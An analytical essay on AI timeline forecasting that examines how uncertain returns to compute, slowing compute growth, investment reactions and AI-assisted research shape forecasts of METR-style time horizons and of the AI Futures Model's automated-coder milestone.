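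If the guess is roughly right, training compute and algorithmic progress tend to slow down together. For a forecaster who uses effective compute, this increases the error in *g* without linking it to *k*. Suppose the hardware and algorithm parts of the 4 doublings a year each have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. The relative error of *g* is 25% if the two parts are independent and 35% if they are perfectly correlated. With these as the log standard deviations, and with *g* and *k* uncorrelated, the range of dates is 2.0 to 8.1 years in the first case and 1.8 to 9.0 years in the second.

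Labour complicates this, because AI companies have been hiring about as fast as they have been buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of two to three times a year at frontier developers. A historical ratio of capability growth to compute growth therefore includes gains that came from the researchers' work. If hiring and compute growth slow together, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both, the ratio will stay about the same. If companies keep hiring while compute growth slows, each doubling of compute will seem to bring more capability, which is a negative link between *g* and *k*.

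The link is probably weak. Whitfill and colleagues extended their model to include staff, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so the measured returns rose by a tenth. This assumes that researchers can partly substitute for compute, which nobody has established. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between them, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all and large when it easily can. The estimate is 2.58 if research depends on the total amount of compute, and −0.10, in effect zero, if it depends on the number of experiments near the size of frontier models. In the second case, extra researchers would achieve little without extra compute.

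AI systems that do research create a link in the other direction. Higher returns mean more capable systems, which improve algorithms faster and so raise the growth of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over the 16 ECI points gained since early 2025, that is about 9% more research per point. In their model, AI progress accelerates without any growth in compute or staff only if the gain reaches 15% per point.

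Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate the size of the link, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. With a fourfold productivity gain, each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56% through better AI researchers, then 0.56² %, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. If the returns were 10% higher, 0.56 would become 0.62 and the total would be 2.6%, so effective compute would eventually grow about 15% faster. With a twofold gain, it would grow only 4% faster. The lower figure seems more believable, because they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and they take their returns from a line through many developers' models, which tends to be too steep.

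### Do investors stop paying when returns disappoint?

Investment is the link that matters most for late dates. Suppose returns turn out to be 0.25 instead of 0.5. The target is 8 years away if compute keeps doubling four times a year, but 16 years away if investors react by cutting that to two doublings a year.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect such a reaction. A thousandfold expansion in compute would be ruinous if it failed, so investors are more likely to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund another. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it argues, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until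 about 2050. Both make arguments about what investors will do but don't measure how investors have responded to disappointing models.

OpenAI's recent trouble suggests that funding can falter for reasons other than low returns to compute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, flat over two months and 20% below internal expectations. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after reducing both the amount and its target valuation. But GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI, so the returns to compute, in the sense of *k*, hadn't obviously fallen short of expectations. Investors care about revenue, which also depends on competitors, prices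 and whether people like using the model.

There is also little sign yet that compute growth is falling. In November, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year. Any reaction to returns would take time to show, because developers commit to compute long before they know what it will earn. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes billions for computing capacity while its customers can leave at any time. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations, and that nobody has credibly estimated how capabilities affect financing costs. A positive link between the two errors is therefore plausible, but its size is conjecture.

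The link could even be negative for a while. Whitfill gives a hypothetical case in which Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and so can release the leading model without scaling as far. Good returns would then reduce demand for compute, and a developer with poor returns might have to buy more to keep up. This is also conjecture, and it seems less likely to hold once money runs short.

The link through investment is probably stronger when returns are disappointing than when they are good. Investors can cancel a data centre quickly, but Epoch AI estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five years, so even excellent returns can't raise compute growth much in the short term. A single correlation coefficient assumes the link is equally strong in both cases, so a forecaster who uses one may get the early dates right but give too little weight to the late ones.

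### Why independent draws can be too wide or too narrow

Mismeasured past compute makes the errors cancel, while investors' reactions make them compound. It is possible to keep the two apart by asking how the future will differ from the past. Suppose that future returns are *u* times past returns, and that future compute growth is *v* times past growth. Then

$$T = \frac{n}{(v\,g_p)\,(u\,h/g_p)} = \frac{n}{h\,u\,v}.$$

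The forecast now depends on the past growth of capability, which is fairly well known, and two multipliers for change, because past compute growth cancels out. Investors can affect only the multipliers. They see how capable the models are and what they paid for them, so an outsider's wrong estimate of how many operations OpenAI used in 2024 doesn't change their decisions.

A simulation that draws *g* and *k* independently from published ranges doesn't make this distinction. If the published ranges are wide mainly because past compute is poorly known, and compute stays on trend, the simulation's forecast range is too wide because it includes errors that should cancel. With the log standard deviations used above, it gives 2.0 to 8.1 years when the right range is 2.7 to 6.0. If the published ranges are wide mainly because returns and compute growth may change, and low returns would reduce investment,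 the forecast range is too narrow because the simulation draws too few cases in which both are low or both are high. It still gives 2.0 to 8.1 years, but with a correlation of 0.6 the right range is 1.6 to 9.7.

Running the simulation over the past few years is a better test than checking that each input has a sensible range, which won't reveal either problem. If many of the draws of *g* and *k* multiply to a rate of progress inconsistent with METR's data, the draws should have been negatively correlated. Drawing *h*, *u* and *v* instead, with a correlation only between *u* and *v*, avoids the problem.

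### Why not just extrapolate the calendar trend?

If the errors in *g* and *k* cancel on trend, a forecaster can reasonably ignore both and extrapolate the growth of capability when the target is a year or two away and there is no sign that compute growth is changing. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, puts a target eight doublings away 2.3 to 3.5 years from now. No separate estimate of the returns is nearly as precise. The calendar trend also includes the effects of better data, more researchers and anything else that has been growing steadily, so the forecaster doesn't have to identify them.

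The forecast is less precise than the interval suggests, because the forecaster has to choose which period to measure the trend over. METR's doubling times for 2019 to 2025, since 2023 and since 2024 put the same target 4.3, 2.9 and 1.9 years away, respectively. Splitting the trend into compute and returns doesn't help with this choice, because the data don't show which of the two changed.

The calendar trend fails when its causes can't continue. Training compute has been growing faster than developers' total stock of compute because developers have been giving training runs a larger share. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for only another year or two after the growth of the total slows. A trend line through past models doesn't reflect this limit. Forecasters also can't use it to estimate what would happen under different conditions, such as how much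 a limit on chip production would delay the target, because every past observation comes from a period of rapid growth in compute.

Between the two methods there is a compromise, which starts from the calendar trend and subtracts only what is lost. If training compute growth falls from *c*ₚ to *c*_f doublings a year and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, then

$$T = \frac{n}{h - k\,(c_p - c_f)}.$$

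Here *k* is the slope with fixed algorithms, and an error in it matters only in proportion to the slowdown. If training compute growth in the running example halves, *k* values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 put the date 5.2, 5.6 and 6.1 years away. A higher *k* now makes the date later because it implies that more of the past progress came from compute growth, half of which has been lost. If algorithmic progress also halves, the date is 8 years away for any value of *k*, so the forecaster mainly needs to know how much of algorithmic progress depends on compute.

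## What happens to the uncertainty if compute growth slows?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that all algorithmic progress depends on compute, so slower growth in compute slows AI progress in the same proportion. Using OpenAI's spending plans as a guide to future compute, they forecast that AI systems will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, four years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend. If returns are lower than they assume, the delay could be much longer, because more of the required compute doublings would come after growth has slowed.

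### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

The forecast starts from the historical ratio of growth in the time horizon to growth in total research compute, which is about 1. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030 to work out how fast research compute would grow each year. They then multiply each year's growth by the ratio to get the growth of the time horizon. With a ratio of 1, the horizon quadruples in a year when compute quadruples, but only doubles in a year when compute doubles. The forecast date is when these yearly gains bring the horizon to one month.

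Without a slowdown, the trend in time horizons reaches one month of work, about 167 hours, in autumn 2029. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024. One month is 8 doublings away, which take 4.8 years at 218 days each. Whitfill and colleagues also get 2029 from the trend, and 2033 if compute growth slows. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the forecast by seven years.

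The delay is longer at 80% because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. It therefore needs more doublings to reach a month, and the extra ones all come in the slow years. Suppose effective compute in the running example doubles 4 times a year for three years and 1.5 times a year after that, so that each doubling takes eight months instead of three. With returns of 0.5, a target 6 capability doublings away needs 12 compute doublings, which fit into the first three years, so there is no delay. A target 8 capability doublings away arrives 1.7 years late, one 10 away 3.3 years late, and one 16 away 8.3 years late.

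### Low returns leave more for the slow years

The forecast uses a single value of the ratio, so the published curves don't include any error in it. The gap between 2029 and 2033 comes only from the change in compute growth. We can estimate what error in the returns would add by combining the same two-speed path with the earlier normal distribution for *k*, which has a relative error of 25%. The table shows the 95th percentile, median and 5th percentile of *k*.

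| Returns (*k*) | Compute doublings needed | Of which after year 3 | Years with slowdown | Years without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.706 | 11.3 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.294 | 27.2 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

The slowdown doesn't change the early date, but it delays the median by 1.7 years and the late date by 6.3 years. This is because returns of 0.706 would bring AI to the target before compute growth slows, while returns of 0.294 would leave more than half of the required doublings until after the slowdown begins. The 90% range widens from 4.0 years to 10.3, even though the uncertainty about returns is unchanged.

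For returns below two thirds, the date is

$$T = 3 + \frac{8/k - 12}{1.5} = \frac{5.33}{k} - 5.$$

If compute growth slows, returns that are 1% lower make the wait about 1.9% longer near the median, compared with 1% under steady growth. The mean wait becomes about 6.5 years, which is ten months longer than the median. Under steady growth, the difference was four months.

The constant in the numerator matters most for very late dates. It has risen by the ratio of the two growth rates, from 2 to 5.33, so those dates become about 2.7 times as likely. If the standard deviation of *k* is 0.25, the chance of an arrival more than a century away rises from about 0.4% to just over 1%.

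These dates also depend on when the slowdown starts. If it started after two years instead of three, the dates would fall at 4.2, 7.3 and 14.8 years. Even the optimistic date would then come after fast compute growth had ended.

The drop from 4 doublings a year to 1.5 assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with hardware. If training compute alone slowed by that proportion, from 2.32 doublings a year to 0.87, and algorithms kept adding 1.68, the median date would be 4.6 years away and the late date 9.0. Assuming that algorithms slow too therefore delays the median date by about one year and the late date by about four.

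### When returns fall as compute grows

Returns might also fall during the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues test this with their curved fit to the Llama and Qwen models:

$$\log Y = \text{constant} + b\,\frac{X^{\rho}-1}{\rho}.$$

Here *Y* is the time horizon and *X* is training compute. On logarithmic scales, the slope of this curve is *bX*^ρ. If ρ is zero, the slope is constant and the curve is the earlier straight line. The estimate of ρ is negative, so each doubling of compute multiplies the slope by 2^ρ, which is less than 1.

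The curve has a partial R² of 0.972, compared with 0.949 for the line, so it explains almost half of the variation that the line leaves unexplained. But an extra parameter nearly always improves a fit, and with only two model families, a few large models can produce most of the bend. The researchers also call the evidence weak.

To forecast with the curve, they assume that training takes a tenth of total research compute and re-estimate the contribution of algorithms so that the model fits past data. The slowdown then delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. They therefore treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns are falling, and as an upper bound if returns are rising.

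The forecast may underestimate the delay even when it assumes falling returns. In the main model, the horizon depends on effective compute, so better algorithms should reduce the returns just as more hardware does. But in this forecast, the slope falls only as hardware grows.

In the running example, suppose that returns start at 0.5 and fall by 3% with every compute doubling. (The 3% is an illustration, not their estimate.) At a steady 4 doublings a year, the target arrives in 5.4 years; with the slowdown, it arrives in 9.3. The slowdown delays the target by about 4 years instead of 1.7 because falling returns raise the number of compute doublings needed from 16 to 21.5, and the extra doublings all come in the slow period.

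An error in the starting value of returns affects the forecast far more here. If returns start at 0.706, the target is reached in 4.1 years, but if they start at 0.294, it takes 32. Returns that start at 0.5 and shrink by 3% each time can never add up to more than 0.5/0.03, or 16.7, capability doublings. If they start below 0.24, which has a probability of about 2%, the total stays below the 8 doublings needed to reach the target. With constant returns, the target was unreachable only if returns were zero or less, but with falling returns it can be unreachable even though more compute always helps.

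### Hiring and reallocation

A developer that can't get more chips could still hire more researchers. As mentioned earlier, halving compute growth in the version of the model with staff cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. It is surprising that the difference is so small, because this version gives labour about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. With the paper's inputs, the yearly number of horizon doublings is roughly

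$$0.454 \times (1.31 \times \text{compute doublings} + 0.64 \times \text{staff doublings}).$$

OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, or 0.68 doublings. If compute quadruples each year, staff growth accounts for about 14% of horizon growth. If compute stopped growing and hiring continued, the horizon would double about once every five years.

Developers could also move chips from experiments to training. The main forecast assumes that compute for the two grows at the same rate. The paper shows that the error from this assumption disappears if the current split already balances their returns, and suggests that such a split is plausible. But this conflicts with its assumption that training takes a tenth of research compute. That would give experiments about nine times as much compute as training, while balancing the returns requires roughly equal amounts.

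Developers may therefore be able to offset some of the slowdown by shifting compute from experiments to training. Raising training's share from 10% to 40% would quadruple training compute and cut experimental compute by a third. In the paper's model, the net gain is eventually about 1.4 doublings of effective compute, or just under a year of progress at the slow rate in the running example, but a developer can only make this shift once.

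### What if AI systems do the research?

The staff in the formula are human. If AI systems can do the same work, the effective number of staff could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year, and software progress could speed up further software progress. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility in their main model by assuming that only experimental compute improves algorithms.

METR predicted in its original time-horizon paper that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of horizons. But it also predicted that AI systems would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time until horizons reached one month. The best models now have horizons of roughly tens of hours.

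The twofold speedup that METR found at Anthropic suggests that the loop has started. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is a direct problem for a forecast that ties the growth of horizons to the growth of compute.

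The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Still, a forecasting model that assumes no feedback now looks hard to defend.

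Whether feedback removes the late tail depends on when it begins. Suppose, in the running example with the slowdown, that AI systems double the growth of effective compute once the time horizon has doubled 5 times, from one hour to 32. The illustrative calculation below compares this with a case where growth is doubled from the start.

| Returns (*k*) | No feedback, years | Feedback from 32 hours, years | Feedback from the start, years |
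|---|---|---|---|
| 0.706 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.294 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

If the feedback starts when the horizon reaches 32 hours, the late date comes 3.4 years earlier but is still 2.6 times as far away as the median. Low returns delay the feedback as well as the target. At returns of 0.294, the horizon doesn't reach 32 hours until year 6, long after compute growth has slowed. For returns close to zero, the feedback shortens the wait by only about a fifth, so the chance of a very late date also falls by about a fifth.

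If the feedback is already under way, much more of the progress comes before the slowdown, and the range narrows to less than three years. But the late date in the last column is probably too early, because it assumes AI systems help research equally whether returns are high or low. With low returns, the systems would be less capable and would presumably help less.

### Is compute growth slowing?

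Growth in OpenAI's compute hasn't slowed yet. The company had about 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, or roughly fourfold a year, after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast another fourfold increase in 2026. Research compute has grown more slowly than the total, because the share going to research and training fell to about half in 2025, with the rest serving users.

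OpenAI has also raised its spending plans. Whitfill and colleagues cite a September 2025 article in *The Information* about the company's "$350 billion computing cost problem". In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gave a figure of $750 billion, and OODA Loop attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud providers. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a company presentation from the same month that listed $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Part of the last increase may come from a broader definition, since the presentation counts infrastructure as well as compute.

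The forecast depends on how fast compute grows, so even totals this large could mean a slowdown. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The table assumes that each total covers 2026 to 2030, that spending grows by the same percentage every year, and that a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, the recent trend for AI chips in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The last column applies a ratio of 1 to the running example's target, which is 8 horizon doublings away.

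| Compute path | Spending growth per year | Compute growth per year | Years to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion plan | 45% | 2.2× | 7.2 |
| $750 billion plan | 57% | 2.3× | 6.5 |
| $856 billion plan | 64% | 2.5× | 6.2 |
| Pace of 2024 and 2025 | – | 4× | 4.0 |

Adding $256 billion to the plan brings the target only a year closer. Even under the largest plan, compute would grow much more slowly than it has recently, so the basic premise of Whitfill and colleagues still holds, although 2033 is probably somewhat late if OpenAI carries out its newer plans.

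The smooth path also probably overstates growth in the later years. On the $856 billion plan, OpenAI would spend about $366 billion on compute in 2030, more than the $350 billion of revenue it projects for that year. A more believable schedule would put more of the spending early, with faster growth at first and a sharper slowdown later. OpenAI also rents most of its chips, and Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so its spending may buy less compute than the 49% suggests.

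Uncertainty about the ratio matters as much as the difference between the plans. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year and OpenAI's computing power about twice a year, so the ratio is near 1.4 instead of 1. At 1.4, the $856 billion plan reaches the target in 4.4 years instead of 6.2. But the recent ratio may not last. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance as well as a steeper trend, and a ratio measured across a jump is too high for the years after it.

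Another company could reach the target before OpenAI. Anthropic's compute is probably growing even faster, according to Epoch AI. But the world's supply of chips will eventually limit both companies, and Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of when. Together the two companies used about 15 to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. The running example's slowdown after three years is therefore plausible, though somewhat early if chip supply is the cause.

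The world's supply of computing power is already growing more slowly than OpenAI's. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other data suggest that growth isn't slowing further. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

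Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, training runs for frontier models would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers compensated by using more chips at once.

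## How do simulation models of AI timelines treat the returns?

Some forecasters use simulations to cover more combinations of changing returns and slowing compute than they could work out by hand. A simulation draws all of the inputs at random and runs AI development forward many times. One of the most detailed is the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project. Only three of its 33 parameters describe how the time horizon responds to effective compute, but they are among those that affect the forecast date most.

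### From time horizon to a compute requirement

The model's first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI system that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. Predicting when it will arrive requires an estimate of how much effective compute such a system needs. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, says in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the time horizon is used only to make this estimate.

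The model starts from METR's chart of time horizon against release date, using the horizon at 80% success. It replaces each date with an estimate of the effective compute the leading developer would have had by then if humans had done all the research. The model then extends the resulting curve of time horizon against effective compute until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. A separate part of the model simulates how soon effective compute reaches that level, given projections of chips and staff and the growing help from AI systems.

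The three inputs that determine the curve and its end point are:

- the *present doubling time* of the horizon, for which the median was 5.5 months in December 2025;
- the *difficulty growth factor*, *d*, by which each horizon doubling takes longer or shorter than the one before;
- the *required horizon*, for which Eli Lifland's median was 125 years of human work and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's authors, was 3 years.

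Each input has a probability distribution. The one for *d* extends above 1, so it includes cases in which doublings get harder. The developers also specified correlations between the speed at which AI systems get better at coding and the speed at which they get better at choosing experiments. These mostly affect what happens after the automated coder arrives. The developers didn't specify a correlation between the returns and investment in compute, which would matter more for the late dates.

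### A sum of doublings

If the difficulty growth factor *d* is anything other than 1, the returns change with each horizon doubling. In the running example, the first horizon doubling takes two doublings of effective compute, so *k* starts at 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, the second takes 1.8, and *k* rises to 0.56. By the eighth, *k* is 1.05. If *d* is 1.1, *k* falls to 0.26 by the eighth doubling.

Let *k*₁ be the returns during the first doubling. The effective compute needed for *n* horizon doublings, itself measured in doublings, is

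$$N = \frac{1}{k_1}\left(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1}\right).$$

Multiplying the sum in brackets by *d* moves every term up one place. Subtracting the result from the original sum cancels everything except the first and last terms, leaving 1 − *d*ⁿ. The sum is therefore (1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*), and if compute growth *g* is steady, the date is

$$T = \frac{N}{g} = \frac{1}{g k_1}\cdot\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}.$$

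When *d* is exactly 1, every term is 1 and the formula goes back to *n*/(*gk*).

The table applies this to the running example, in which the first doubling takes six months. It adds two more distant targets, one working year (11 doublings from one hour) and 125 working years (18 doublings). The last column uses the previous section's slowdown, from 4 doublings of effective compute a year to 1.5 after three years. All the figures are illustrative.

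| *d* | Years to 256 hours | Years to 1 working year | Years to 125 working years | Years to 125 working years, with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| 1.1 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 22.8 | 55.8 |

The three values of *d* are evenly spaced, but the resulting dates are skewed, and much more so when the requirement is higher. The choice between Kokotajlo's kind of requirement and Lifland's hardly matters if *d* is 0.9, because raising the requirement from 1 year to 125 delays the date by only ten months. If *d* is 1.1, the delay is more than 13 years.

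When *d* is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − *d*), however many doublings it includes. At 0.9, that limit is 10 times the length of the first doubling, or 5 years. Each doubling would be shorter than the last, and the time horizon would become infinite after 5 years.

The late tail also differs from the one produced by dividing by uncertain returns. Suppose that *d* is normally distributed around 1, with a 5% chance of being below 0.9 and a 5% chance of being above 1.1. With steady compute growth, the 95th percentile for the 125-year target is 22.8 years and the 99th is about 35. In the earlier example where *k* had a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95th percentile was almost the same, at 22.5 years, but the 99th was "never". The tails differ because the date is now a sum of powers of *d*, which all have finite averages if *d* is normal. A large *d* makes every doubling harder than the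 last, but each one still takes a finite amount of compute. The model also starts from a doubling *time*, so a draw of that input can imply zero present returns only if the doubling time is infinite.

### Should the time horizon become infinite?

The developers favour values of *d* below 1 mainly on theoretical grounds. They expect that AI systems will eventually outperform humans at coding tasks of any length, which would make the time horizon infinite. The horizon could never become infinite if every doubling took the same amount of time.

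A toy model that the AI Futures Project uses to defend this view shows how it could happen. Suppose that an AI system does better than a human on short tasks but that the human gains more from each extra hour. If the AI starts one unit of performance ahead, and the human gains 1 unit an hour while the AI gains 0.5, the human catches up after two hours, so the AI's horizon is two hours. If the AI's rate improves to 0.75, its horizon is four hours, and at 0.875 it is eight. Each doubling takes half as much improvement as the last. At a rate of 1, the human never catches up. (These numbers are an illustration.)

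One reader, a physicist, objected that an AI would not need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing code does about 10 years of coding, so an AI with a reliable 10-year horizon would already be superhuman, and its horizon could keep growing exponentially after that. The developers replied that it was reasonable to assume an exponential trend and a lower requirement, and that users could enter those assumptions into the model.

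If somebody who believes in *d* = 1 also has reason to choose a lower requirement, a simulation should draw the two inputs as correlated. In the table, *d* = 0.9 with a 125-year requirement gives 4.2 years, and *d* = 1 with a 1-year requirement gives 5.5. Drawing the inputs independently also produces the mismatched pairs, with *d* = 0.9 and a 1-year requirement giving 3.4 years, and *d* = 1 and a 125-year requirement giving 9.0. Kokotajlo recognised the problem, noting that the required horizon was "kinda up in the air" under a pure exponential.

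Another commenter's objection seems deeper to me. They argued that an infinite horizon follows from how METR defines the measure, and doesn't make AI systems any more capable at a given level of effective compute.

On this view, learning that *d* is low shouldn't by itself make the forecast date for the automated coder earlier. The developers replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that a system can do the coding.

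### What METR's data show about the shape

METR's results don't determine the value of *d*. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses them with a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI system together. It then fits four curves to ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic and a power law allow faster growth, and an S-shaped curve levels off. All four fit about equally well. The mean date for a 125-year horizon at 50% success is July 2032 with the straight line, June 2030 with the power law and December 2029 with the quadratic. With the S-shaped curve, the horizon almost never reaches 125 years.

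The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, as any *d* below 1 implies if compute growth is steady. The estimate of that date barely moved from the analyst's starting assumption, so the data provide almost no evidence about it. But the fitted power law doesn't support slower-than-exponential growth, which is some evidence against values of *d* above 1. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time-horizon work, replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly steeper power law. Adding the older results didn't change the comparison much.

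Kokotajlo is inclined to doubt that the faster trend since 2024 shows doublings getting easier, because other benchmarks sped up at the same time and there is no theoretical reason for their trends to become infinite. Developers also began to scale up reinforcement learning in 2024, and they can't keep doing so at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute.

The meaning of the longest horizons is also unclear. Kwa pointed out in a January 2026 post for METR that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. An AI system with a 3-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a 3-year project with normal supervision or with none, and METR has no tasks to test which.

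### How far the inputs move the date

In a note for METR the following month, Kwa found that changing *d* alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The late date appears to come from setting *d* to 1 and keeping Lifland's other settings, although another user who did this got 2042. Values above 1 would delay it further. One of the model's developers raised *d* to 0.99 and got January 2040, about the same date that a present doubling time of 9.5 months would give.

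The forecast is less sensitive under Kokotajlo's settings, where assuming purely exponential growth delayed the date by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, in line with the recent trend, even purely exponential growth gave 2030.

A rough calculation shows why the two forecasters' dates respond so differently. METR's 80% horizon for the best models of late 2025 was around 42 minutes. Kokotajlo's requirement of 3 working years is 13 doublings from there, and Lifland's requirement of 125 working years is 18.5. If each doubling took 5.5 months, the horizon would reach Kokotajlo's requirement in late 2031 and Lifland's in mid-2034. The model's dates are two or three years later than this for Kokotajlo and 8 to 15 years later for Lifland. Most of the extra time must come from slower growth in compute and staff, which affects the more distant target far more. If each doubling took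 four months, the horizon would reach Kokotajlo's requirement in spring 2030, before the slowdown has much effect, and the model also gives 2030.

The group's earlier model, published with the *AI 2027* scenario, supports the same conclusion. It projected faster growth in compute and more help from AI systems, and switching it from a superexponential to an exponential trend delayed a similar milestone by only 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028.

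New data have since brought the dates forward. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

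### Where Lifland's late dates come from

With Lifland's parameters, the model's output had a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland adjusted this output to produce the December 2025 forecast, which has a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The adjustment widened the gap between the median and the 90th percentile from about 31 years to more than 52, so 40% of the final gap came from judgement. Lifland lengthened the forecast mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model leaves out.

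The 31 years in the simulation reflect both uncertain returns and slower growth in inputs. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed the long right tail to both the structure of the distribution and slower growth in compute and labour in later years, but didn't say how much each contributes.

In the illustrative table, the date for the 125-year target is 14 years later at *d* = 1.1 than at *d* = 1 if compute growth is steady, and 37 years later with the slowdown. By that measure, uncertain returns account for a little over a third of the 37-year gap and the slowdown for the rest. But if everybody knew *d*, the slowdown would produce no gap. It would only move the forecast back, by ten years when *d* is 1. The late dates need both weak returns and slower compute growth, so any exact division of the gap between them is arbitrary.

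Kokotajlo gives much less probability to very late dates than Lifland does. After moving the model's dates back by a year and widening the range, Kokotajlo put the chance that AGI still doesn't exist in 2050 at 6%. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder, a less demanding milestone, would arrive after 2085.

### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's February note for METR presents an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no time horizons. It follows the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI systems can do, and asks when that share reaches 99%. The two main equations are

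$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta},$$

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = v\,\ln\frac{CS}{E}.$$

In the first, *S* is the efficiency of software, *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is compute. The researchers work only on tasks AI can't do, so automating half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and a higher β means software gets harder to improve as it gets better.

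The second equation contains the returns that matter for the date. *CS* is effective compute, *E* is the amount at which AI systems can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa puts a distribution on the reciprocal, 1/*v*, which ranges from 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes *e*^(1/*v*) times as much effective compute, which is 4.5 times as much at the low end of that range and 67 times as much at the high end.

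Rearranging the equation gives the growth in effective compute needed to go from today's share, *f*₀, to 99%:

$$\Delta \ln(CS) = \frac{1}{v}\left(\ln 99 - \ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}\right).$$

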